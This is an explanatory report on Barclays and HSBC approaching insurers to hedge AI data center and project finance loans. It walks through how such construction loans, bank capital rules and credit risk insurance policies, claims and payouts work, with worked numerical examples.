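# Barclays, HSBC and credit insurance on AI data center debt

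## How do banks come to hold AI data center debt?

*Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026) reported that in late October 2026 the British bank Barclays was sounding out insurers about covering it against default on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt. A day later, Bloomberg reported that HSBC, also based in London, was holding similar early talks about project finance loans, some of them for data centers. A project finance loan goes to a company set up for one project, which repays it mainly from that project's income.

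A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to run them. The main users of large AI data centers are hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon; neoclouds, which are newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out computing capacity for AI and usually borrow heavily; and AI labs such as Anthropic, which develop the models. Many of these companies rent space in data centers instead of building their own. Whoever builds the data center then needs billions of dollars before any rent comes in, and often borrows it from banks during construction.

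### How much money is involved

The consulting firm McKinsey has projected that the world will spend $6.7 trillion on data centers by 2030, a figure that Duarte and Shaw cite. *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, a September 2026 Chinese-language article by 高 that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that the five big US cloud companies plan more than $750 billion of capital spending in 2026 and should pass $1.1 trillion in 2027. It adds that AI capital spending could total $5.5 trillion by 2030. This newer figure covers only AI, while McKinsey counted all data centers, so the lower total does not mean that forecasters have cut their estimates.

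Much of this spending is financed with debt. Goldman Sachs Research estimates that hyperscalers will issue $250 billion of debt in fiscal 2026 and $420 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). The 2026 figure is about a third of the cloud companies' planned spending for that year, though the two counts may not cover the same companies. JPMorgan expects the market for highly rated corporate debt to supply more than $2.1 trillion for data centers over five years, and the market for riskier bonds and loans to supply about $350 billion more, as 高 also reports.

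Those totals are mostly bonds, which investors buy, and they don't show bank lending separately. The banks' share is hard to determine because construction loans are private contracts, but the large deals that reporters have traced give a minimum. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of *Financial Times* reporting, describes banks spending months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on projects linked to the software and cloud company Oracle. With the roughly $15 billion loan described below, banks had agreed to lend about $65 billion to a handful of projects.

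### One loan, step by step

The $15 billion loan is for a campus in Hubbard, Texas, about 70 miles south of Dallas. Nexus Data Centers, the developer, is building it on 2,900 acres, and Anthropic will be the main tenant.

A developer begins with land, permits and a plan for power, and borrowing at this stage is expensive. When Eagle Point Credit Management, an investment firm, came to the Hubbard project in September 2025, it planned to lend only about $150 million, secured on the land, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic德州数据中心获13亿私募贷，规模一年翻近9倍* (2026). At the end of 2025, Eagle Point held a loan to a Nexus affiliate at 11 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark US overnight interest rate, according to a securities filing cited in Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing*.

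In a typical deal, the developer sets up a project company to own the site and sign the contracts. The project company borrows the money, and if it defaults, the lenders can take the site and its income but have little or no claim on the developer's other assets. Banks are willing to lend to a company with no history and a half-finished building because a tenant has already signed a long lease.

At Hubbard, the lease alone was not enough for the lenders. Google, which has an investment-grade credit rating (the upper band, for safer borrowers), agreed to guarantee Anthropic's obligations. According to Tolomia (2026), *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan*, the guarantees cover four Anthropic leases and the contracts for power from an on-site 1.6-gigawatt gas plant. Google gave only the minimum that the lenders needed and expected a stake of about 20% in the project in return. These terms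 date from July 31, when the parties were still negotiating, so the signed contracts may differ in detail.

Morgan Stanley led the group of banks. Their debt consists of a $14 billion bridge loan, which is a short-term loan that the borrower means to replace with longer-term debt, and a revolving credit facility, which the borrower can draw on, repay and draw on again. Eagle Point and other investors lent about $1.3 billion more. Their loan ranks below the banks' debt, so it takes losses first and usually earns a higher return. Dina (2026), in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*, puts the package at roughly $16 billion and reports Eagle Point's statement that its loan completed the financing for the first phase and let Nexus make its final decision to invest. The banks' part was therefore presumably in place by August 20. Anthropic is financing the AI chips separately,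 through an arrangement with the chip company Broadcom.

Banks normally commit the full amount of a construction loan at signing, and the borrower draws it in stages as work proceeds. The AI cloud company Nscale (2026) announced two such loans, one of up to $1.85 billion for a site in Texas and one of up to $1.2 billion for a site in North Carolina. Staged drawing protects the lender from paying for work that nobody has done. However, the amount at risk grows month by month and peaks close to completion, and a bank that no longer wants to lend to the sector must still pay out what it promised, as long as the borrower meets the conditions.

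In the last step, refinancing, the project company sells bonds or takes out other long-term debt to repay the banks, which then lend the money elsewhere. The standard order is to refinance after completion, when construction risk is over and rent is coming in. The Hubbard banks wanted to refinance sooner. State filings that Octus found give completion dates of October 2027 for the first building and January 2028 for the second, but one of Octus's sources expected bonds or loans to replace the bridge loan in the fall of 2026, about a year before the first building was due to be finished.

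That timing matters because, as Colliander reports, Google's support takes effect only once the data center is finished. Until then, whoever holds the debt carries the risk of delays and cost overruns. For this reason, the *Financial Times*'s sources expected the bonds to be rated speculative or "junk", meaning below investment grade, despite Google's backing. Nexus also had to obtain a credit rating before it could sell them. 董's *AI基建债成了烫手山芋*, a Chinese-language account of the same report, adds that the banks planned to split the debt into several bonds and might place part of it in the market for riskier corporate loans.

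The market for bonds backed by data centers themselves, another refinancing route, is much too small for a loan this large. These bonds raised $15.5 billion in all of 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds*), the size of the Hubbard loan alone.

### Where a bank gets stuck

A bank that arranges a loan of this size does not intend to keep all of it. It commits to lend a large amount, sells parts of the loan to other lenders, and expects refinancing to repay the rest. It may be left holding more of the debt than it planned if other lenders won't buy or the borrower can't refinance.

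Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico that Oracle is to rent, is the clearest case so far. Oracle's lease commitment helped the developers raise about $18 billion from about 20 banks in 2025, according to Peck (2026) in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*. The banks then tried to sell the loan to more investors, but sales stalled. By September 2026 they were offering it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar and keeping more Oracle-related debt than they had planned, 高 reports. A bank might prefer to wait because selling $500 million of the loan at 90 cents would mean booking a $50 million loss immediately, even though the borrower has missed no payments. Keeping the loan avoids that loss but leaves the bank with all of the risk.

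Construction can also run late. Over the summer, the state land commissioner rejected part of the plans for Jupiter. In September, Oracle sent the project's developer a force majeure notice, invoking a contract clause that covers events outside a party's control, and reserved its right to delay lease payments. Peck stresses that the notice did not cancel the lease, and Oracle maintained that the project was on schedule. Even so, a lender counting on rent from a certain date could no longer be sure it would start then.

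Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers that want to connect to the state grid and barred further approvals until the audit is finished, according to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*. Hubbard's gas plant is there partly to avoid such delays, but it means lenders must judge a power station and a data center in one loan. 董 points to an earlier project with its own power supply, Meta's Project Walleye, which had to offer investors a higher yield to make up for the extra risk.

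### Whose credit the debt rests on

"AI debt" covers borrowing by very different parties, and a bank's position depends on which of them has to pay.

A project company repays its loan from the project's income, so in practice its lenders depend on the tenant and any guarantor. Global Data Center Hub, an analyst service that Colliander cites, argues that the Hubbard banks are pricing their loans on Google's balance sheet and that Anthropic's credit only determines whether Google has to pay. That seems right for the finished campus, but it understates the risk during construction, when Google's support has not yet begun and the lenders depend on Nexus to finish the job.

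Some projects lack a backer as creditworthy as Google. In August 2025 the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025) announced that its client Galaxy Digital had closed a $1.4 billion project loan for its Helios campus in West Texas, where the customer is CoreWeave. The lenders therefore depend on a neocloud for repayment. By October 2026 CoreWeave's five-year bond yielded 15%, according to a press report quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). The price of credit default swaps on the company, traded contracts that pay out if it defaults, implied a chance of more than 60% that it would fail to service its debts within five years. Such prices tend to overstate the true odds of default, because sellers charge for bearing the risk as well as for the loss they expect, but CoreWeave's are still far higher than Google's.

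A direct loan to a neocloud is backed by the whole company and any assets it pledges. In October 2026, the neocloud Nebius took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup for data center development, chips and general purposes. Reuters reports that Nebius had been exploring a bond issue in September but dropped the idea, so the bank loan may have taken the place of a bond.

A hyperscaler repays its bonds from the earnings of the whole company, so repayment doesn't depend on any one data center. These bonds make up most of the borrowing but relatively little of the banks' exposure, because banks arrange the sale and generally keep little of the debt. The bonds' risk varies by company. Oracle, which Peck ranks as the weakest of the hyperscalers, was one step above junk after the rating agency S&P downgraded it in July.

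Project companies also issue bonds, so the term "bond" alone does not indicate whose credit backs the debt. In December 2025, a company indirectly owned by the cryptocurrency miner TeraWulf and the cloud start-up Fluidstack offered $1.28 billion of five-year notes for a data center in Abernathy, Texas, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025). Buyers of those notes took on the credit risk of a single project, much as a construction lender does.

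### Why holding too much is a problem even if nobody defaults

Banks lend mostly with money from depositors and bondholders, so rules require them to hold regulatory capital, which is shareholders' money and similar funds that can take losses before depositors do. To work out how much capital it needs, a bank multiplies each loan by a percentage called the risk weight, which is higher for riskier borrowers. The total is its risk-weighted assets, and its capital must equal at least a set share of that total.

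Suppose a bank signs for $1 billion of a construction loan, meaning to keep $300 million and sell the rest. Take a risk weight of 100% and a bank that aims to hold capital equal to 13% of risk-weighted assets. Once the developer has drawn all the money, the plan would tie up $300 million × 100% × 13%, or $39 million of capital. If the sale fails, the bank needs $130 million. The extra $91 million could have supported another $700 million of lending at the same risk weight, and it stays tied up until somebody refinances the loan. (Money that the bank has promised and the borrower has not yet drawn uses capital as well, at a reduced rate.)

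Exposure limits, as well as capital, constrain how much banks can lend. International standards generally cap a bank's exposure to a single borrower, or to a group of connected borrowers, at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the part best able to absorb losses. Banks usually set tighter limits of their own and add limits for whole industries, for which the standards have no equivalent cap. Data center debt strains both the borrower and industry limits. Each project company is a separate borrower on paper, but lending to ten that lease to Oracle leaves a bank heavily exposed to Oracle, and a careful risk manager will add those loans together.

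JPMorgan reported $29 billion of loans outstanding at the end of September 2026 in a property category that includes data centers. The category made up 12% of the bank's commercial real estate lending, up from 8% three years earlier, and was its second largest after apartment buildings, according to Reuters. The $29 billion includes loans for other kinds of property and may leave out data center loans that JPMorgan books elsewhere. Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that debt investors' books "have become full".

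A bank in that position may have to turn down the next deal even if it has willing borrowers, sound tenants and no missed payments. Alternatively, it can transfer some of its existing risk to others. Duarte and Shaw report that Barclays was approaching insurers to make room for more lending.

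## What did Barclays and HSBC ask insurers for?

Barclays' inquiry covered more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt. The size of HSBC's is not public. Neither bank had settled on a deal when Bloomberg reported the talks, and most of the details come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

### Barclays

The people who spoke to Duarte and Shaw said Barclays had been assessing insurers' appetite for the risk "in recent weeks". They described the talks as exploratory and said the bank had not yet decided the size or timing of any deal. Barclays declined to comment.

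Barclays asked about credit risk insurance, which pays a lender an agreed share of its loss when a named borrower fails to pay. The only detail about the terms comes from one source, who said Barclays wanted insurers to cover more than 50% of the credit risk on some of the loans.

The $10 billion is therefore the amount of debt under discussion, and the amount of insurance could be much lower. Suppose Barclays obtained 60% cover on half of a $10 billion portfolio and 30% cover on the other half. Insurers would be liable for at most $4.5 billion, and Barclays would carry the risk on the remaining $5.5 billion. Those percentages are invented, because Bloomberg's source did not say how many loans "some" meant or how much cover Barclays wanted on the rest.

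It is also unclear who the borrowers are. "Debt to finance artificial intelligence infrastructure", as Bloomberg put it, could mean construction loans to project companies, loans to neoclouds or credit lines for the hyperscalers themselves. An insurer would charge far more to cover a loan that depends on CoreWeave than one that depends on Google, so the risk in a $10 billion request would vary greatly with the borrower.

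Bloomberg also did not say whether the total includes money that Barclays has promised but borrowers have not yet drawn. A bank that has signed $10 billion of construction loans might so far have paid out less than half. The figure presumably counts only Barclays' share of each loan, since a lender can normally insure only its own losses.

Bloomberg published its original story between October 26 and October 29. The story quotes remarks that an executive at the investment firm Citadel made on "Monday", which was October 26, and the trade publication *Insurance Journal* had reprinted it by late morning in London on October 29. If Barclays had been talking to insurers for some weeks by then, it probably began before it published its third-quarter results on October 22.

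### HSBC

HSBC's request was broader in that it went beyond AI. Duarte and Baigorri (2026), in *HSBC Seeks to Hedge Data Center Debt With Credit Risk Insurance*, reported that the bank was in preliminary discussions with insurers about a series of project finance deals, some of them for AI infrastructure. Their sources said the talks might not lead to any deals. Duarte and Baigorri did not identify the other projects, though banks commonly use project finance for power stations, wind farms and toll roads.

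There is no HSBC figure to compare with Barclays' $10 billion. Beinsure's *HSBC Holdings seeks credit risk insurance for AI data center loans* (2026), a trade site's summary of Bloomberg's story, lists the size of the possible deals, their pricing and the insurers involved as undisclosed. Bloomberg published the story between October 27 and 29, because it mentions HSBC's October 27 earnings call as "this week" and Beinsure's summary is dated October 29. *Insurance Journal* reprinted the story on October 30.

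Before the talks on the mixed group of projects, HSBC had gauged insurers' interest in covering a portfolio made up solely of data center loans. Bloomberg's sources did not say when this happened or how insurers responded.

Insurers may have been reluctant to take on a portfolio exposed to a single industry, and HSBC may then have proposed a mixture they would find easier to accept. Duarte and Baigorri note that some insurers had little capacity left, and an insurer near its limit for data centers could still cover a wind farm. However, HSBC may simply have wanted to reduce risk across its project finance lending. Nobody has said publicly what happened to the data center portfolio, and HSBC could have been pursuing both requests at once.

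Unlike Barclays, HSBC responded. A representative told Bloomberg that the plans were part of the bank's normal portfolio management and that its exposure to data centers was small. This implies that the plans were real, so the evidence for HSBC's talks is stronger than for Barclays'. The representative did not confirm details such as the earlier approach to insurers about data centers alone.

### HSBC's other hedge

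HSBC approached investors as well as insurers. In September, Bloomberg reported that the bank was planning a significant risk transfer (SRT), a deal in which investors take the first losses on a pool of loans that stays on the bank's books, in return for regular payments. *AI融資丨滙控傳通過SRT交易對沖數據中心貸款風險*, an account of that report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, says HSBC was in preliminary talks with investors about more than $1 billion of loans for data centers and other AI infrastructure. The terms, including the size, could still change. HSBC declined to comment at the time.

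Chinese-language media reported the news on September 18, in 金融界's *汇丰拟就逾10亿美元数据中心相关贷款筹划风险转移交易* (2026). Nearly six weeks later, Duarte and Baigorri wrote that HSBC "has been working on" the SRT, and they did not describe it as complete. The data center inquiry to insurers is undated, so it may have come before or after the approach to SRT investors.

### What the banks have disclosed about their data center lending

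Neither bank's comments to Bloomberg included a figure for its data center lending, but HSBC's chief financial officer, Pam Kaur, described her bank's on the October 27 earnings call. She said HSBC was "not a big player at all in the US in data center lending" or in Asia, and that the business was "not a significant part of our growth story". 东方财富网's *汇丰控股财务总监：对数据中心的贷款“规模非常小* (2026), a one-line report published the same day on a Chinese financial news site, says she called the bank's data center loans "very small" (in translation).

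Kaur spoke on or before the day Bloomberg published its insurance story, so she was probably not responding to it. But investors had known about the planned SRT for more than five weeks and had an obvious reason to ask about data centers.

Kaur's comments don't show how much HSBC has lent to data centers. "Small player" describes the bank's place in the market, and the quoted remark covers the US and Asia but not Europe or the Middle East, where HSBC also lends. Whether the loans are small also depends on what they are measured against. HSBC (2026) gave its total assets as $3,445 billion at the end of September in its notice of the call. The SRT pool of just over $1 billion is about 0.03% of that. Data center loans ten times the size of the pool, about as much as Barclays reportedly wants to insure, would still be only 0.3% of HSBC's assets. Kaur's comments suggest a lower figure but don't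 rule this one out.

The size of Barclays' request is the best guide to its exposure. If the sources are right, the bank has lent or promised at least $10 billion to AI infrastructure, because it would have no reason to seek cover on loans it did not hold or expect to hold. Its full exposure could be larger, since banks don't have to insure every loan.

Barclays has published its exposure to one type of lending before, when investors were worried about it. In October 2025, after losing £110 million on the collapse of Tricolor, a US car dealer and lender, it said its private credit exposure was about £20 billion, roughly 70% of it in the US, according to FStech's *Barclays takes £110m hit from Tricolor collapse and lifts car finance provision*. Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks, and Barclays lends to those funds. Some of the funds may hold data center debt, but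 the £20 billion covers many other kinds of lending, so it can't be used as an estimate of Barclays' data center exposure.

The two banks' third-quarter results show no obvious sign of distress. According to onvista's *Barclays steigert Gewinn weniger als gedacht* (2026), a German news agency report, Barclays' profit for shareholders rose 13% from a year earlier to £1.65 billion, partly because the bank set aside less money for loans that might go bad. Income at its investment bank was roughly flat and fell short of analysts' expectations. HSBC also benefited from lower expected credit losses, according to Morningstar's *HSBC Profit Growth Misses, Plans $1 Billion Buyback* (2026). Both banks announced share buybacks, of £500 million at Barclays and up to $1 billion at HSBC, which they would not have done if they were desperate for capital.

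These results are weak evidence about data centers. A bank's total for expected credit losses covers mortgages, credit cards and company loans worldwide, so a fall in one area can hide a rise in another. A construction loan can also lose market value long before the borrower misses a payment, as the Project Jupiter debt did.

The banks' capital ratios are no more specific. Barclays' *Q3 2026 Pillar 3 Report* (2026) puts the core capital of Barclays Bank PLC, the subsidiary that contains the investment bank, at 12.4% of risk-weighted assets at the end of September. HSBC's *Interim Results 2026* (2026) gives a ratio of 14.1% for the whole group at mid-year, down 0.8 percentage points since December. These ratios don't show that Barclays needed relief more than HSBC did, because they cover a subsidiary and a group at different dates.

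The table sets the two cases side by side and separates the sources' claims from the banks' own statements.

| | Barclays | HSBC |
|---|---|---|
| **From unnamed sources** | | |
| Debt discussed with insurers | More than $10 billion for AI infrastructure | A series of project finance deals, some for AI infrastructure; total unknown |
| Share of the risk to insure | More than 50% on some loans (one source) | Unknown |
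| Stage in late October | Exploratory; size and timing undecided | Preliminary; might lead to no deals |
| Earlier approaches | None mentioned | Insurers, about a portfolio of data center loans only; investors, about an SRT on more than $1 billion of loans |
| **From the bank** | | |
| Comment on the insurance talks | Declined to comment | Normal portfolio management |
| Description of its data center lending | None given to Bloomberg | "Small"; not a big player in the US or Asia |

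### Why would a bank with a small exposure seek two hedges?

It seems odd that HSBC would discuss data center lending with both SRT investors and insurers within a few months if, as it says, that lending is minor.

HSBC may never have meant to buy both kinds of protection for the same loans, since that would mean paying twice for much of the same cover. The SRT pool consists of AI infrastructure loans, while the insurance talks in October included other projects, so the two plans could apply to different loans. Alternatively, HSBC may have offered one portfolio of data center loans to both insurers and SRT investors to see which gave better terms. The earlier approach to insurers would fit that explanation. Approaching both groups takes little effort and gives the bank an alternative if one set of talks fails.

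An exposure can also be small for the whole bank but large for the team that manages it, because a project finance team has a far smaller budget for losses than the group does. If the SRT pool contained five loans of $200 million each, one default would have little effect on HSBC's accounts but could wipe out the team's profit for the year. A team close to its limit for data centers would also want to hedge, regardless of the bank's size.

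The need for capital is a less convincing reason. At a risk weight of 100% and HSBC's mid-year capital ratio of 14.1%, $1 billion of loans ties up about $141 million of capital. SRTs release less than the full amount in practice, and even the full amount would be only about a seventh of what HSBC plans to spend on its latest buyback. Kaur's remarks also make it harder to argue that HSBC wanted to make room for more data center loans, the purpose Bloomberg gave for Barclays' talks. HSBC could use the freed capital for other lending, but the sum is modest for a bank of its size.

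Some evidence supports the claim that this is normal portfolio management. Bloomberg's *HSBC Plans Risk Transfer Linked to £3 Billion of Corporate Loans* (2025) reported that in October 2025, well before it turned to data centers, HSBC was planning an SRT on about £3 billion of company loans. That pool was several times the size of the one HSBC discussed in September 2026.

Still, the 2025 deal was to cover ordinary corporate loans, both investment-grade and riskier ones. In 2026 HSBC singled out one industry twice, once with SRT investors and once with insurers. It may have done this because investors were asking specifically for data center risk, which can pay them well. The simpler explanation is that HSBC wanted less of that risk itself. Both could be true, and neither contradicts the bank's description of its exposure as small, since a bank that regularly passes on the risk of a certain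 kind of loan tends to have little exposure to it.

### Since October

There seem to have been no reports of an HSBC deal since the October story, and no denial from the bank. It is unclear whether Barclays has since bought cover. Either bank could have done so without it being reported, because credit insurance policies are private contracts that banks rarely announce, and many require the bank to keep the cover secret even from the borrower.

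## How does credit risk insurance on a loan work?

Credit risk insurance usually covers a missed payment whatever the cause. Barclays and HSBC have not published the terms they discussed with insurers, but the London market has a model policy that shows the usual terms. Banks, insurers, brokers and law firms drafted it together, according to the Loan Market Association's *LMA publishes a model form CRI policy document* (2022). Insurers' trade bodies then added notes on its clauses in the Lloyd's Market Association's *IUA/LMA User Guide to LMA Credit Risk Insurance Policy* (2022). The model is a starting point for negotiation, so a policy on a data center loan could differ on almost any term.

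The model covers a single borrower. A bank insuring a portfolio like Barclays' would need a separate policy for each borrower, or a master policy to which it adds loans one at a time.

### How it differs from insurance on the building

In news reports, "data center insurance" can refer to property insurance or credit risk insurance. The developer or owner usually buys property insurance, which pays to repair or replace buildings and equipment after a fire, a flood or other physical damage. The bank holds credit risk insurance, which pays out when loan payments are overdue.

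If a fire destroys a half-finished data hall, the property insurers pay for rebuilding, and the credit insurers owe nothing as long as the borrower keeps up its payments. If the tenant abandons an undamaged building and the borrower runs out of money, only the credit insurers pay.

A bank may benefit from both the borrower's property insurance and its own credit insurance. Lenders often ask to be the "loss payee" on a borrower's property policy, so that the insurer pays them directly. The law firm Pinsent Masons says a loss payee usually has to comply with the policy's conditions, such as time limits, and that under some wordings the borrower can redirect the money before the insurer pays it. A credit policy gives the bank its own contract with the insurers. However, if the bank has already put a property payout towards the overdue debt, the credit insurers pay their percentage of only the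 amount still overdue, so the bank can't collect twice for the same loss.

### Taking out a policy

A bank normally starts with a broker, such as Aon or Marsh, which sends details of the loan to insurers. Each insurer independently assesses the borrower and decides how much of the risk to take. For a large loan, the broker usually has to combine several insurers on one policy.

Each of those insurers is liable only for its own share. If five insurers take $50 million each and one collapses, the other four don't have to cover its share. Banks therefore care about the insurers' credit ratings, and the model policy lets the bank cancel an insurer's share if its rating falls below an agreed minimum, typically A-.

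The bank and the insurers also agree on the insured percentage, which is the share of each loss that the insurers will pay. The International Association of Credit Portfolio Managers surveyed 42 commercial banks and four development banks for its *2025 Global Survey on Credit Risk Insurance* (2026). In mid-2025, insurance covered about 44% of the total amount of the loans these banks had insured. Barclays reportedly wanted more than 50% on some loans, which is above average but not extreme. According to notes in the model policy, insurers often bear 90% of the cost of recovering a debt, which suggests that some policies cover nearly the whole loan.

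Insurers require the bank to keep some of the risk because the bank still manages the loan. It monitors the borrower, votes on changes to the loan's terms and negotiates if something goes wrong. A bank with no money at stake might check the borrower less carefully or give up too early on recovering the debt.

The share of a loan the bank must keep can be smaller than the share it leaves uninsured. For example, a bank might insure 50% of a loan under a policy that requires it to bear the risk on at least 20% itself. It could then sell or hedge the remaining 30%. The model still lets other parts of the bank hedge against the borrower's industry or country, provided that the team responsible for the loan isn't directly involved.

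The bank pays a premium over the life of the policy, normally out of the interest it earns on the loan. If the borrower repays early, the bank can cancel the policy and stop paying, although insurers usually require a minimum premium. A high minimum would make cover expensive for a bridge loan like the one at Hubbard, which the banks hoped to refinance within months.

Whether the bank can tell the borrower about the insurance depends on the insurance contract. Under the Lloyd's Market Association version, the bank can't reveal the policy without the insurers' consent, except to listed parties such as regulators and professional advisers. The borrower is only an optional addition to that list. According to the notes, a borrower might behave differently if it knew about the insurance, presumably because it might pay other creditors first if a missed payment would hurt them more. The borrower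 may still guess, because if the loan contract prevents the bank from sharing confidential documents, the bank has to seek permission before showing them to insurers.

### Exclusions and the bank's duties

The model policy has few exclusions, and most of them concern the bank's own conduct. Insurers don't pay to the extent that the bank caused the missed payment through crime or fraud, or by seriously breaching the loan contract. They also exclude losses caused by the bank's insolvency and, in many policies, by nuclear, chemical or biological incidents. The model policy has no exclusion for construction delays, cost overruns or a tenant that stops paying rent. An optional clause confirms that the policy still pays if a cyberattack caused the default.

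With so few exclusions, a bank is more likely to lose its cover by failing in one of its duties. Before the policy starts, it must give insurers a fair picture of the loan. The model limits this duty to what the bank's deal team knows or would have learned from the checks it would make on a loan it didn't plan to insure.

Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, insurers can refuse every claim if the bank withheld important information deliberately or recklessly. For an honest mistake, the result depends on what the insurers would have done with the information. If they would have charged twice the premium, for instance, they can cut the claim by half.

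The bank must also get the insurers' written consent before agreeing to any important change to the loan, including a waiver of its rights. If the bank breaks this promise, it can lose its cover even if the change had nothing to do with the eventual default. The model includes an exception for when other lenders outvote the bank, which is important for a loan with 20 lenders, like Project Jupiter's.

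### What matters most during construction

These duties are harder to meet on an unfinished data center than on a completed one with a rent-paying tenant, because much more changes after the policy begins. A developer may replace a contractor, exceed its budget or miss a deadline, and each time it may need the lenders to waive or rewrite a loan condition. The bank has to decide whether the change is important enough to need the insurers' consent. If it is, the bank has to wait for their answer while the builders wait to be paid.

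A construction lender also still has money to pay out, which creates a risk whether it pays or refuses. If the bank wrongly refuses to pay the developer and the project fails as a result, insurers could argue that the bank caused the loss by breaching the loan contract. If it pays despite an unmet condition, they could argue that it waived its rights without permission. A bank that has already repaid itself or fully paid out a loan doesn't face this problem.

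Disclosure is especially important for a bank that seeks insurance after making the loan, as Barclays appears to have been doing. By then its deal team may have months of engineers' reports, warnings about permits and emails about late equipment. The bank can't rely on the optimistic forecasts the developer gave at signing if its staff have since learned otherwise.

A delay doesn't trigger a claim by itself. Oracle's notice reserving its right to delay rent on Project Jupiter, for example, would not have entitled an insured lender to any money while the project company was still paying its debts. With a construction loan, the borrower can often pay interest out of the loan itself and doesn't owe the principal until the end, so a project could be in serious trouble for a year before it misses a payment.

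If the developer asks for more time to repay, the bank again needs the insurers' consent. The two sides should then adjust the policy to fit the new dates. If they can't agree on how, an optional clause in the model keeps the policy running on the original dates, and the insurers pay as though the extension had never happened. The Lloyd's Market Association notes suggest that insurers may want to leave this clause out until they have experience with the bank. For a loan on an unfinished building, the clause could determine whether the bank still has usable cover after a six-month delay.

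The model also requires the bank to make reasonable efforts to keep the obligations of the borrower and other parties, such as guarantors, legally enforceable. At Hubbard, that would include Google's support, on which much of the loan's value depends.

### Making a claim

The bank must tell the insurers when the borrower misses a payment, or earlier if it expects the borrower to miss one. Under the model policy, late notice doesn't cancel the cover.

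A waiting period follows, which gives the borrower time to pay or negotiate. It usually lasts 90 to 180 days, according to ITFA's *Credit Insurance Mandate* (2024), a set of presentations to European bank regulators from the International Trade and Forfaiting Association and other industry groups. The bank also submits a proof of loss, a form stating what the borrower owed and didn't pay, with supporting documents. The insurer can ask for more information and must explain any rejection in writing. The bank can then correct the claim and resubmit it.

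Insurers pay the insured percentage of whatever is still overdue. The cover normally includes principal and, if the parties agree, ordinary interest, but not penalty interest or fees. The bank doesn't have to sue the borrower or sell the data center before claiming. This can get the bank its money much sooner, because selling a half-built site could take years.

After a serious default, lenders often demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, which is known as acceleration. The insurers can then choose to pay their share of the whole loan at once, or to pay only as each instalment would have fallen due under the original schedule. A bank with a valid claim on a five-year loan could therefore wait several years for full payment.

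Once the insurers have paid, they gain rights to their part of the debt. The bank and insurers use any money recovered later to cover each side's recovery costs, then divide the rest in proportion to their shares of the loss.

### A $500 million example

Suppose a bank lends $500 million to a data center project for three years and insures 50% of it. The borrower pays interest throughout but can't repay the principal at the end. Selling the data center eventually brings in $300 million, or 60% of the loan.

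Banks and insurers rarely publish premium rates, so this example assumes a premium of 1% a year on the insured $250 million, or $2.5 million a year. The table leaves out interest and legal costs.

| Event | Bank ($ million) | Insurers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank pays out the loan | −500 | 0 |
| Bank pays premiums for three years | −7.5 | +7.5 |
| Insurers pay the claim, after the waiting period | +250 | −250 |
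| Bank and insurers share the sale proceeds | +150 | +150 |
| **Final result** | **−107.5** | **−92.5** |

Without insurance, the bank would have lost $200 million. The policy reduces its loss by $92.5 million, which is the insurers' half of the loss minus the premiums. It also gives the bank $250 million well before the sale.

The insurers have to pay the full $250 million first, but their final loss is much smaller. At this premium and recovery rate, they would break even before expenses if about 2.5% of such loans defaulted each year. They would lose money if the default rate were higher or the sale price lower.

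The timing changes if the borrower defaults after one year and the lenders demand the whole $500 million. The insurers could still pay $250 million after the waiting period and then collect $150 million from the sale of the data center. If they instead pay on the loan's original schedule, the bank may sell the data center before the principal would have fallen due. That would leave $200 million unpaid, of which the insurers would owe $100 million. Either way, the bank receives $400 million from the sale and the claim, but on the original schedule it may wait two more years for the insurers' money, and the insurers never have to pay out $250 million.

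The bank also depends on every insurer being able to pay. If five insurers covered equal shares and one failed and paid nothing, the bank would receive $50 million less when it claimed. It should recover about $30 million of that from the sale, leaving it about $20 million worse off.

### Do insurers pay?

Recent surveys report almost no refused claims. Insurers paid 100% of the claims that banks reported for 2023 and 2024, according to IACPM. ITFA (2025) analyzed nine banks' records of 1,087 claims on 151 defaulted loans between 2009 and 2023, and insurers had paid every claim in full. The banks still lost about 6% of the insured amount after allowing for the time they waited to be paid. There were about seven claims per loan, probably because a bank often has to claim for each missed instalment separately.

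This evidence comes from banks, which would have little reason to hide an insurer's refusal to pay. But IACPM didn't check the banks' answers, the nine banks chose to contribute their records, and ITFA was using the data to argue for lower capital requirements on insured loans.

Insurers and brokers report a similar record. All claims by regulated financial institutions in 2024 succeeded, with some minor delays, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Annual Trade Credit Claims Survey 2025* (2025). The association's *Annual Trade Credit Survey* (2026) counted 136 payable claims worth $438 million for 2025. Insurers paid three of them late and had not paid another four, worth $89 million, by the end of the year because they were waiting for clarity about sanctions.

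However, the 2026 survey counts only claims that the insurer was contractually required to accept. If an insurer refused a claim because the bank broke the policy's terms, the survey might not have counted it. The survey is therefore better evidence that insurers pay valid claims than that banks' claims are nearly always valid.

Older figures do include disputed claims. A2Z Risk Services, the consultancy that compiles the Lloyd's surveys, reported in the ITFA presentations that insurers paid 97% of claims in full between 2007 and 2020. They disputed the other 3%, worth $685 million, and eventually paid 44% of that amount. A2Z blamed the disputes on operational failures by the banks.

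A2Z estimated that banks had lost less than 2% this way, but that seems too low, because they did not receive about $380 million, or roughly 9% to 10% of the money claimed. The 3% must refer to the number of claims, since the $685 million in dispute was at least 15% of the money claimed. The disputed claims averaged nearly $40 million each, compared with about $6.5 million for those paid in full. A few very large disputes may account for this difference, but insurers may also look harder for a bank's mistakes when more money is at stake.

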